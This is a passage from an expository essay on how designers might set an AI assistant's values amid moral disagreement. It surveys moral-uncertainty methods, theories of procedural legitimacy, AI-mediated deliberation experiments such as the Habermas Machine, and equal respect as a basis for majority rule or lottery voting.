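As in bargaining between people, the Nash solution does not depend on the scales. It also stays the same if a theory is split into identical parts. But the method needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Theories do not really bargain, so there is no fact about what that outcome would be, and the designer has to choose it. If she starts from the lowest score each theory gives to any option, which is 0 for all three, the solution is Y. If she starts from the lottery without deals, the solution is a gamble with about an 89 per cent chance of Y and an 11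 per cent chance of X.

The starting point can even bring back fanaticism. Suppose a theory with 99 per cent credence prefers option A to option B by one point, and a theory with 1 per cent credence prefers B to A by one point. If disagreement would be 1,000 points worse than B according to the first theory, but only 1 point worse than A according to the second, the Nash product favours B.

Someone also has to decide which choices to bargain over together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction, while common-sense morality strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping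 the homeless. If she applies the Nash method to each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, which has an expected score of 0 under both theories. If she applies it to both choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both theories.

The weighted sum does not have this problem as long as the two issues are independent. This is one reason Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer it to their own bargaining method. Newberry and Ord's parliament has a similar difficulty, because grouping more decisions allows better trades but makes the outcome much harder to work out. An assistant that handles each request separately would miss such trades, and a designer who wanted them would have to choose which requests to group.

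### What the Moral Parliament Tool shows

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built its *Moral Parliament Tool* mainly for donors. The tool lets users try several of these methods on the same set of moral views. Users choose worldviews, which combine a moral theory with attitudes to matters such as risk, and decide how many delegates each one gets. The tool then divides a budget among hypothetical charities.

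The researchers modeled the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, using its 2019 survey as a rough guide. They assigned about two thirds of the delegates to various kinds of utilitarianism and compared nine projects on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes.

| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Most credible theory | Mostly to preventing global catastrophes |
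| Expected choiceworthiness | To shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting (instant run-off) | All to shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | To a mixture of causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Nash bargaining | To the widest mixture, much as if each worldview had spent its own share |

The worldviews, their weights and the projects were the same each time, so the method alone produced these differences. Rethink Priorities concludes that uncertainty about morality leads to "another level of uncertainty over metanormative methods", meaning methods for deciding between moral views.

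Some of the differences come from how the researchers built the tool. As Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains, delegates in the ranked choice vote choose between single projects rather than ways of dividing the budget, so one project always gets everything. In the approval vote, delegates accept any division that gives them at least 80 per cent of what they could get from their ideal one. The Nash method starts with each worldview spending its own share, and the result usually stays close to that because deals that benefit everyone are fairly rare in the tool.

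The researchers also found it hard to agree on scores for the projects. When they increased the assumed scale of one project tenfold, it went from doing poorly to being a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. The tool is therefore good evidence that the method can matter a great deal, but not of how often it would matter in other decisions. Methods do sometimes agree, as in a later exercise where Rethink Priorities found that the Borda rule and ranked choice voting both picked shrimp as the single best group to help.

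### Do the weights express evidence or favour?

Defenders of these methods can reply that a theory's weight reflects the evidence for it and does not favour anyone. A designer who gives theory 1 a credence of 40 per cent is judging how good the arguments for it are, just as a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 40 per cent is judging the evidence for rain. Anyone who disagrees with the designer can offer better arguments.

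If there are moral facts, this is a strong reply. It explains why a popular theory need not get much weight and why splitting a theory should make no difference. It also means a designer who raises a theory's weight because she likes it is making a mistake by her own standards.

Even then, the designer has to decide whose credences to use. After reading the same arguments, one careful person could assign 40 per cent to theory 1 and 35 per cent to theory 2, while another did the reverse. Following the most credible theory would then lead to X with the first person's credences and Z with the second's, although the weighted sum would be highest for Y with either. Much of the evidence for moral theories consists of intuitions about cases, and people who disagree about morality often have different intuitions. Evidence for the theories also can't settle how to compare their scales or how the delegates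 should vote.

The reply is weaker when the weights come from counting people, as they often do in work on AI. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) treats credences as a stand-in for the proportion of people who support each theory, and cites several earlier papers that use moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups. Rethink Priorities likewise advises users that the number of delegates may reflect how much weight each stakeholder should get. But a theory that 40 per cent of people support does not necessarily have a 40 per cent chance of being true. It might still be fair to give those people 40 per cent of the influence, but that is a claim about their standing and needs the same defence as one person, one vote.

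Szabo and Modgil's own proposal mixes the two kinds of weight. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or a stock of scarce insulin in the left-hand one. The robot has little time or computing power, so its forecast of how many people the insulin would save is unreliable. They would therefore reduce the weight of utilitarianism, for example to a tenth, when the robot evaluates the left-hand room but not the right-hand one.

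They prove that adjustments like this can violate the weak Pareto principle, so that the robot ranks one option above another even though every theory ranks it below. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule-based theory scores the left-hand room 2 and the right-hand room 1, while utilitarianism scores them 10 and 9. With equal weights of 0.5, the left-hand room wins by 6 to 5. If utilitarianism's weight for that room alone falls to 0.05, the room's score drops to 1.5, or about 2.7 if its weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The right-hand room, still at 5, now wins although both theories prefer the left.

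Szabo and Modgil think this may be acceptable, because the robot has good reason to distrust one of the scores. But if the weights represent people, half the population loses most of its influence over the left-hand room because the robot has a slow processor. It might be better to correct the forecast inside utilitarianism's score and leave the weights unchanged.

If there are no moral facts, 40 per cent cannot be the chance that theory 1 is true. It could instead be the chance that someone would believe theory 1 after long reflection, which evidence can still support. The defenders' reply then works for one person making up her own mind, provided that her reflection would lead to a definite view. It still fails for an assistant with millions of users, because reflection might lead some of them to theory 1 and others to theory 2 without either group being mistaken. The designer would then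 have to decide how much influence each group should have, and she could not settle that with more evidence about what they would believe.

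## Legitimacy from fairness, accuracy or deliberation

Voting rules, bargains and moral parliaments all depend on choices that somebody can dispute. A designer can accept this and try to make the decision legitimate rather than neutral, so that the people who lose have good reason to go along with it even though they still think it is wrong. Most people already treat tax laws they disagree with this way.

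How much legitimacy an AI system needs depends partly on whether people can avoid it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, describe an assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, the company that set its values coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket does. If she has no practical alternative because the assistant has become the standard way to shop, the company needs a justification it can give her. It could say that the process for choosing those values was fair, that it tends to reach the right answer, or that it required people to give one another reasons before they decided.

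### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by whether there is a separate standard for a right result and whether the procedure is sure to meet it.

- Perfect procedural justice has a separate standard and a procedure that always meets it. If several people want equal slices of a cake, the one who cuts it can take the last slice.
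- Imperfect procedural justice has a separate standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, but even a careful trial sometimes fails.
- Pure procedural justice has no separate standard. If gamblers freely make fair bets, however the money ends up is fair, because fair bets led to it.

Rawls added that pure procedural justice requires somebody to actually carry out the procedure. A gambler cannot take another's money on the grounds that he could have won it in a fair game. So a developer who only predicts how people would have voted cannot claim the fairness of a real vote.

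People can call the result of the vote on the assisted dying essay mistaken if the vote is like a trial, but not if it is like gambling. If it is like a trial, they will also want to know how often such votes go wrong. Rawls grouped legislation with trials, because a parliament can pass an unjust law by a just procedure.

### Pure proceduralism and the coin flip

Pure proceduralism is the view that an outcome is legitimate because the procedure was fair, with no separate standard of correctness. It is most appealing when people disagree about what makes an outcome correct. For example, two people who will never agree about assisted dying can both see that they had one vote each.

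David Estlund objects in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a coin flip is also fair. If 60 people want the essay and 40 want the assistant to decline, a coin flip treats all 100 people alike. But few people would want to settle important laws this way. Estlund concludes that people who prefer voting must value something besides fairness, and he thinks they value it because votes tend to produce better decisions.

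One reply to Estlund is that the coin ignores what people think. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority rule gives each person's view as much weight as possible while giving everyone else's the same weight. Estlund's side could respond by replacing the coin with a ballot drawn at random, which takes account of people's views and gives every voter the same chance of deciding.

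Waldron's argument still favours majority rule over this lottery, at least in some conditions. With 101 voters, a person decides a majority vote when the other 100 split evenly. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, this happens about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent under the lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general result, the Rae-Taylor theorem, which shows that majority rule gives everyone the highest expected gain if each voter is equally likely to prefer either of two options and gains the same amount from getting her way. In the 101-voter example, a voter would get her way about 54 per cent of the time under majority rule and 50 per cent with a coin toss.

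But the 40 people who want the assistant to decline may already know how the others lean. If each of the other 100 voters has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the essay, the chance of an even split falls to about 1 per cent, no better than under the lottery. A group that expects to lose every vote by 60 to 40 would do much better with random ballots, which would give it 40 per cent of the decisions.

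A pure proceduralist could instead accept that a coin flip would be legitimate and prefer voting for another reason, such as that people comply more readily with a vote. This position is consistent, but it makes legitimacy rather easy to achieve.

Pure proceduralism is based on equal treatment, which its defenders usually justify by equal respect for persons. People probably disagree about equal treatment much less than about outcomes, since both sides of the assisted dying debate mostly accept that each person should get one vote. But coin flips, random ballots, plurality voting and the Borda rule all treat people equally. To prefer majority rule, a designer also needs Waldron's idea that each person should have as much influence as equality allows, and a permanent minority has reason to doubt that such influence matters much.

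### Epistemic proceduralism and the jury theorem

Estlund defends a form of epistemic proceduralism, on which a procedure's legitimacy depends partly on its tendency to reach correct decisions. He compares democracy to a jury. A jailer who thinks the jury made a mistake should still respect the verdict of a properly run trial, because such trials are much better than chance at finding the truth. A trial is an example of what Rawls calls imperfect procedural justice, but it still has authority over people who disagree with its verdict.

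Basing legitimacy on accuracy seems to support letting experts decide. Estlund replies that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. The claim that a procedure is accurate must also be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, and reasonable people can dispute who the moral experts are.

The best-known argument that large groups are accurate is the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If three voters are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

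| How often each voter is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | About 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | About 2% |

The theorem assumes that voters are competent, meaning that each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, as the last row shows.

It also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. If the 101 voters all copy one of three opinion leaders, with roughly a third following each, the majority is right only 64.8 per cent of the time. Similarly, if there is a 10 per cent chance that the evidence everyone relies on is misleading, even a million voters can't be expected to be right more than about 90 per cent of the time. The philosopher Franz Dietrich has argued that nobody can have evidence for both assumptions at once, even if both are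 true.

The theorem doesn't favour ordinary voters over experts either. Steingrüber and Baum point out that its opponents could use it too, by letting only experts vote. Eleven experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time would reach the correct answer in nearly 99 per cent of cases, slightly more often than the 101 ordinary voters.

Estlund argues that the jury theorem is irrelevant to democracy. He relies instead on the claim that democratic procedures are better than chance at avoiding disasters such as war, famine and genocide. Few people dispute that these are bad, so avoiding them is a much less controversial standard than a full theory of justice. But it gives little guidance on whether an AI assistant should write a one-sided essay.

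### If there is no correct answer

The jury theorem is about how often voters are right, so it applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum see this as a problem for people who want AI values decided democratically, because many of them start from uncertainty about whether moral questions have objective answers and then appeal to a theorem that requires such answers.

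Even a moral realist would find the theorem hard to use. Suppose 100 independent voters, each right 60 per cent of the time, favour the essay by 60 to 40. Each vote for it multiplies the odds that it is the right response by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. The 20 extra votes therefore turn even odds into about 3,300 to 1. If the voters are right only 40 per cent of the time, the same result is equally strong evidence that the essay is wrong. Hardly anyone would treat a 60 to 40 vote on a moral question as near-proof, which suggests that few people believe the theorem's assumptions hold for moral questions. To find out whether moral voters are right more than half the time, someone would have to check their answers against the truth they disagree about.

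An anti-realist can still use the theorem for factual parts of the dispute, such as whether one-sided essays change readers' minds. She could also define the correct response as the one people would endorse after long reflection, but the same problem arises as with moral parliaments if reflection would lead people to different responses.

Fabienne Peter defends another option, pure epistemic proceduralism, in *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009). Her view keeps the concern with knowledge but drops the separate standard of correctness. Legitimacy depends on people inquiring together fairly, which means that anyone can raise a criticism, others have to respond to it, and nobody's word counts for more because of wealth or status. An anti-realist can accept all of this. Estlund could ask why anyone should value criticism if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. The best answer is probably that people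 who can't appeal to an agreed standard still owe one another a hearing. But that is a claim about how to treat people, so Peter's view is closer to fairness than to accuracy.

Almost nobody objects to accuracy, but people disagree about what counts as a correct decision about the essay as much as they disagree about the outcome. Peter's standard of fair inquiry is less contested, though someone who thinks scripture or tradition has already settled the question may see no need for the inquiry.

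### Deliberative proceduralism

Deliberative proceduralism holds that legitimacy comes from a free and equal exchange of reasons before a decision. Its most influential defender was the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who died in March 2026. He thought that governments could create legitimacy only by connecting citizens to open and continuing argument, not through power or administrative authority (Chatterjee, 2026, *Jürgen Habermas saw deliberation as democracy's lifeblood*).

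Habermas also answered the regress of justification by arguing that anyone who makes a claim in conversation already assumes that others may challenge it and that she should defend it with reasons. A person who demands a reason for exchanging reasons is therefore taking part in the practice she questions. This may be the closest anyone has come to a stopping point that an objector can't reject. But the argument does not apply to someone who would rather bargain, or vote without discussion. And a person can accept that claims need reasons without accepting that everyone should have an equal say in the decision.

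Joshua Cohen stated the view more exactly in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), arguing that outcomes are legitimate if and only if they could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals. He accepted that even ideal deliberation may not end in agreement, in which case people have to vote. The designer is then back to choosing a voting rule.

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson's *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) bases deliberation on reciprocity, which means giving reasons that others could accept. As well as setting a procedure, their theory protects basic liberties and opportunities, so that a polite, well-informed majority can't vote away someone's freedom of religion. They treat their principles as provisional and open to challenge in further deliberation. This makes the justification partly circular, since people would judge the principles of deliberation by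 deliberating. That may be acceptable to people who already value reciprocity.

Reciprocity is probably more contested than giving each person one vote. A believer whose real reason for opposing assisted dying is religious may have to replace it with one that secular people could accept, while her secular opponent can use his own reasons unchanged. Steingrüber and Baum, who call the regress of justification a "bootstrapping problem" for democratic procedures, also argue that if deliberators keep only what everyone accepts, the result may contain too little to guide an AI system, and that if someone adds more, the people who disagree with the additions can object again.

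### Deliberation and voting cycles

Deliberation might help with voting even when people still disagree afterwards. For example, 100 people might rank writing the full essay (A), writing the essay with the opposing case (B) and declining (C).

| People | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 33 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 32 | C, A, B | C, B, A |

Before they talk, A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35, so the majority preferences form a cycle. They may then come to see the dispute as one about how much one-sided persuasion the assistant should produce. On that scale B lies between A and C, so the 32 people who most want the assistant to decline have reason to prefer B to A. If at least 18 of them make B their second choice, B beats both other options, even though nobody's first choice has changed.

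John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that deliberation can lead people to a "meta-agreement" on what their dispute is about, even if they still disagree on the answer. The main evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and answers the survey again. In 2013, List and three colleagues found that people's rankings fitted a single dimension better after such discussions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, but the question needs more empirical work.

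Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello object that meta-agreement is much more demanding than it sounds. People must agree on which dimension matters, where each option lies on it, and that they should judge the options by it. Someone who sees the essay as a question about an adult's right to information may refuse to place it on a scale of persuasion. Whoever chairs the discussion can also influence which scale people adopt, and this can change which option is in the middle.

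A designer also needs more than the absence of cycles. The first essay profile had no cycle, yet three rules chose three different winners. Deliberation of this kind makes pairwise comparison work better, but it does not show that pairwise comparison is the right rule.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people deliberate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that they called the Habermas Machine and tried it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had four steps:

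1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second, a reward model, predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show.
3. The participants ranked the statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked a winner.
4. They wrote criticisms of the winner, the system produced revised statements, and they voted again. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised one.

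In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who had some training and was promised a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. People chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original in about two thirds of cases.

Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group divided 80–20 scores 60 points. The average score rose by about 8 points, roughly the change from an 80–20 split to an 84–16 split. When 372 other people only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change. The convergence seems to have come from mediation more than from AI, because views also converged when a human mediator's statement won.

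The treatment of minorities is harder to judge. The average minority was 29 per cent of its group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, measured by comparing the texts, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. But people's views moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, than towards the minority, which grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Outside raters saw no difference between human and machine statements in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

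The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. After discussion, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

### The election inside the machine

The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* says the voting rule is the Schulze method and reports that the simulated election did most to produce statements that people endorsed. The rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it compares chains of head-to-head wins, where a chain is as strong as its weakest win. For the 23 voters in the earlier cycle, A beats B directly with 12 votes. But B beats C with 13 and C beats A with 15, so B's chain to A has a strength of 13. This is stronger than A's 12-vote win, so B comes out ahead, whereas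 instant run-off would have chosen A.

The designers wanted a voting rule whose result would not change when clones were added. The Schulze method is one such rule, but there are others, and some protect minorities better. According to the same essay, a different rule could amplify minority voices, and an earlier version of the system tried methods ranging from giving everyone equal weight to considering only the person who disagreed most.

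*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that minorities influenced the Habermas Machine's statements on average, but had no guarantee of influence in any particular case. The paper proposes rules based on the proportional veto core, which give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30 per cent of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to it. In a group of five, three people might rank a majority statement first, a compromise second and a minority statement last, while the other two rank them in reverse. The Schulze method picks the majority statement, which wins 3 to 2 against either of the others. Under the veto rule, each side can block the statement it ranks last, which leaves the compromise.

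Pure proceduralists may like that everyone's ranking has equal weight. But the rankings in the first election are predictions, so Rawls's point that a procedure must actually be carried out applies. The predictions may also be less accurate for some people, especially those who write in non-standard English. People do cast the later votes themselves, but only on statements the machine presents to them.

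The study gives less support to epistemic proceduralists, because it measured endorsement and agreement, not whether the groups reached better decisions. The machine also did not check facts, so its statement may repeat the mistakes of badly informed participants.

For a deliberative proceduralist, the main difficulty is that the participants never talked to one another. Each interacted privately with the machine, which avoids social pressure but replaces much of the exchange of reasons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which doesn't require deliberation to aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by arguing that a group statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

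### Later experiments on AI and deliberation

Later studies have found mixed evidence on whether AI improves group decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and Rothschild, 2025), 281 groups considered which city should host a sporting event, with the relevant information divided among their members. An AI facilitator led people to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members.

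*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided real money between charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus or make participation more equal, and it measurably steered the groups, yet participants preferred having it. People's approval of a process is therefore not enough to show that it treated them fairly or left the decision to them.

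Not everyone approves of using AI to facilitate deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to take part if AI would be the facilitator, though they had not seen what such a system produces.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that goes further by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. The motive is that, although a machine can process thousands of opinions, most people have little time to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. If the representatives were accurate, an epistemic proceduralist might not object. On the deliberative view, though, a decision is supposed to be legitimate because people gave reasons to one another, and under this system they would no longer do so.

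### Unequal power inside a fair process

All three views assume that people can take part on roughly equal terms. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, doubts that real institutions can fully achieve this. Differences in power, expertise and access to information will always give some people more influence over how a system works. Developers know what is in the training data and how the model behaves, while most of the people the model affects can't inspect it or do much to change its goals.

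LaCroix separates three sources of misalignment: a system may pursue the wrong objective, people may lack the information to check it, or it may serve some people's interests at the expense of others'. A fair procedure deals mostly with the third. His main example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Its stated purpose is to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which largely show where police have been. It then sends more police to the same areas, leading to more arrests there. A citizens' assembly could have approved the purpose in a fair vote and still got this result. Similarly, an assembly might vote for "balanced" essays and leave the developer to decide how to measure balance.

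The objection is strongest against pure proceduralism, which holds that an outcome is legitimate only because the process was fair. If powerful people distorted the process, the outcome has no other basis for legitimacy. Epistemic proceduralists can tolerate some inequality as long as decisions remain accurate. But a developer who controls the evidence makes everyone's mistakes more alike, and the jury theorem then gives little reason to expect accuracy. Cohen's view requires agreement among equals, a condition that serious inequality directly violates.

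LaCroix's argument is conceptual and does not measure how much influence developers have over any particular process. It also does not imply that all procedures are equally bad. He accepts that fair procedures can reduce conflict over who has authority, and he wants institutions that keep checking and correcting AI systems after the first decision. Someone still has to judge how much inequality is acceptable, and a developer is badly placed to make that judgment about itself. But some remedies are less controversial than the values in dispute. For example, two people who disagree about assisted dying could both ask a developer to publish its voting rule, explain how it measures balance and let outsiders test the result.

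## Equal respect for persons as a minimal foundation

Waldron's case for majority rule, Peter's standard of fair inquiry and Cohen's ideal of agreement all rest on the assumption that people are equals. Some philosophers think the regress of justification can stop there. They hold that we owe each person equal basic regard, as someone with views and a life of her own. A designer who chooses a procedure using only this value, equal respect, could let the people the system affects decide on the other contested values.

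Equal respect can serve as a foundation only if it assumes little enough for people who disagree about assisted dying to accept it, but is still specific enough for the designer to use it to choose a procedure.

### From respect to neutrality, and from respect to majority rule

Larmore (2005), in *Respect for Persons*, describes political liberalism as the view that many of our deepest moral convictions have no place in the principles by which we live together under law. He rests this view on an idea of respect. An earlier essay of his, *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* (1999), gives the derivation, which runs roughly as follows:

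1. Political principles differ from other moral principles because people think it right to enforce them.
2. A person can think and act for reasons. Anyone who relies on threats alone to make her comply bypasses this capacity and uses only her fear.
3. Respecting her as a person therefore means enforcing only principles that she could see reason to accept.
4. Reasonable people disagree about the good life, so the case for those principles cannot depend on one view of it.

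The conclusion is neutrality in justification. Because the first step concerns enforcement, the argument applies to an AI assistant only to the extent that people have no practical alternative to using it.

Waldron applies respect to the decision procedure itself. He starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics, which Latham-Gambi's *The Circumstances of Politics* defines as a felt need for a common course of action among people who disagree about what it should be. Hobbes thought any decision-maker would do in this situation, as long as the fighting stopped, but Waldron thinks the procedure should also respect each person's judgment, even when others think it mistaken. He thinks giving every vote equal weight does this.

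Charles Beitz had already objected, in *Political Equality* (1989), that equal respect also concerns how people are treated by the outcome. A majority could count every vote correctly and still decide to humiliate somebody. Waldron's reply, as Eisgruber (2002) reports in *Democracy and Disagreement*, is that people disagree about which outcomes are respectful, so a designer who builds one view into the procedure fails to respect everyone who holds another. That leaves only the narrow, procedural sense of respect. Waldron suspects, without claiming to prove it, that majority decision is the only procedure consistent with respect in this sense.

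In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano starts from people's interests rather than their judgments, and argues that justice requires society to advance everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what this involves, and each tends to see it in a way that suits her own life. So institutions must treat people as equals in a way that each person can see. Christiano thinks an equal say in common decisions meets this requirement, because people can recognise it as equal treatment even if they disagree about everything they vote on.

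### Why people count as equals at all

All three arguments assume that people are equals, although they differ in intelligence, self-control and almost everything else that might earn them respect. The usual solution is to base equality on a "range property", which people either have or lack even though the underlying abilities vary. Rawls compared it to being inside a circle, since a point near the centre is no more inside than one near the edge. Anyone whose capacity to act for reasons passes some minimum is then fully a person, however far she exceeds it.

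Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, argues that the differences above the minimum should not matter because respecting people means treating them as "opaque", paying attention only to their outward features as agents and not grading how well they reason. *Basic Equality Revisited* (Carter, 2021) adds that we can have moral reasons to focus on the range property without denying that the other differences exist.

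For a designer, equal respect means that better reasoners should not get extra votes. It probably also counts against giving experienced evaluators more weight on a moral question, which Conitzer and colleagues thought might sometimes be appropriate. It is less clear how far equal respect binds a private company. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, distinguishes a version that applies only to the state from one that also applies to individuals but requires less of them. A developer is not a state, but it has some of a state's power when it sets the values of an assistant used by millions.

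Carter's account explains why someone who already respects people would stop measuring how far they exceed the minimum, but it is less likely to persuade someone who sees no reason to stop. The reason for ignoring those differences is itself an attitude of respect, so in this account equality depends on respect at least as much as the reverse.

### People who reject equal respect or rank it lower

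Larmore objected that individuality, the value Mill appealed to, is too contested to support neutral principles, but Larmore's critics can make the same objection to equal respect.

Few people in modern democracies openly deny that others are their equals. More people accept equality but rank something else above it. Elliott calls people "true believers" if they keep their deepest commitments even against apparently overwhelming reasons, and argues that such people are the main challenge for political liberalism. Suppose a believer thinks that one-sided essays on assisted dying will cause some readers to lose their salvation. She can regard every reader as her equal and for that reason refuse to let a majority put them at risk. To win her agreement, a designer has to persuade her that respect matters more than salvation, which is a much stronger claim than that people are equals.

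Perfectionists accept that we should respect persons but deny that this requires neutrality. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that governments should help people live good lives, and that respecting a person means giving proper weight to her interests. Steven Wall argued in *Liberalism, Perfectionism and Restraint* (1998) that a state can respect people while promoting good ways of living. Another critic, William Galston, thought we respect people by telling them our true reasons for acting, even if they cannot share those reasons. If he is right, Larmore's third step fails, and a developer could respect the 40 people who want the essay by telling them honestly why it thinks they are wrong.

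Harry Frankfurt questioned whether respect for persons has to involve equality. He argued in *Equality and Respect* that when some people have bad lives, the evil is that their lives are bad, not that other people have better ones. Someone who agrees could want an assistant to treat each person well but not care whether it gives them all an equal say.

Equal respect is therefore too substantive a foundation for some people. Its defenders can reply that a foundation may be minimal without being neutral. Larmore explicitly denies that political liberalism is neutral about its own moral basis, and thinks that respect must shape political life "from the outside". In his view, people do not have to agree on respect first, because it gives them a reason to look for agreement. The philosopher Brian Feltham supports part of this reply by arguing that neutrality can't guide anyone by itself, since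 we need other values to decide when and how to be neutral.

Larmore also answers the charge that equal respect is only a local, Western value. He accepts that the idea of equal dignity has roots in particular religious and cultural traditions, but suggests that history may have had to take a certain course before people could appreciate a value that is valid everywhere. He argues that we shouldn't think our beliefs are false just because we could have ended up with different ones. This is a reasonable defence of holding the belief, but it gives someone who lacks it no new reason to adopt it, and she can use the same argument to defend her own beliefs.

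A foundation is therefore minimal if it requires people to give up less than its rivals do. A utilitarian who accepts equal respect can still believe in utilitarianism and argue for it, and gives up only the claim to impose it on others who reasonably reject it. She loses much more if the designer builds in a rival moral theory instead. But the believer who fears for readers' souls may care most about the right to prevent a disaster.

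Besch points out that justifications based on equal respect always give some people, such as those whom liberals consider unreasonable, less say than others or none at all. According to *Should Political Liberals Uphold Universal Values?*, other critics make the opposite complaint, that political liberals lack the moral resources to condemn oppressive practices. Adding moral requirements to the principle of equal respect to satisfy these critics would exclude still more people.

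### Sixty people, forty people and ten decisions

Suppose everyone accepts equal respect. A developer asks 100 people to make ten decisions about how its assistant should handle disputed subjects. Each decision has two options, and the same 60 people are on one side every time, so the other 40 are always in the minority.

| Procedure | Won by the 60 | Won by the 40 | What each person has equally |
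|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 10 | 0 | A vote of the same weight |
| Lottery voting | 6 on average | 4 on average | The same chance of deciding the result |
| Proportional turn-taking | 6 | 4 | The same share of the results, per head |
| Coin flips | 5 on average | 5 on average | The same chance of getting her way |

Lottery voting is another name for deciding by a randomly drawn ballot. Under proportional turn-taking, the two sides divide the ten decisions in proportion to their size.

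Majority rule satisfies the most people. If we count one success each time a person gets the option she wanted, majority rule produces 600 successes out of a possible 1,000, compared with 520 for lottery voting and turn-taking and 500 for coin flips. It also gives nobody in the majority more individual power than anyone in the minority. If one of the 60 changes her mind, the majority still wins by 59 to 41.

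In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) doubts that this is enough. If five people out of nine always vote together, he argues, the other four have votes but no influence. He compares majority rule in such a group to settling a dispute with a biased coin. His real-world example is Luxembourg in the European Economic Community of 1958, which had 1 of the 17 votes when a decision needed 12. The other members had 4 or 2 votes each, so their combined votes were always an even number and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

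Coin flips would give the 40 half the decisions, even though the other side has 20 more people. Saunders thinks half is too many. Philosophers have argued over a similar problem about rescue. John Taurek suggested tossing a coin when we can save either one person or five others, so that everyone has the same chance of survival. T. M. Scanlon replied that the extra people in the larger group could object that their presence made no difference, and concluded that we should save the five. Others have proposed a lottery weighted by numbers, which would give the five a five-in-six chance of being saved. These three answers correspond to coin flips, majority rule and lottery voting.

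Saunders takes the name "lottery voting" from Amar (1984), who proposed the method for electing legislators. Amar's *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* combines four traditional ways of treating people equally: voting, lotteries, quotas and rotation. Saunders extends the method to decisions themselves, so that every group that votes always has some influence. He adds that people would have more reason to persuade one another, because each person won over improves a side's chances, whereas under majority rule a side certain of a majority can stop listening.

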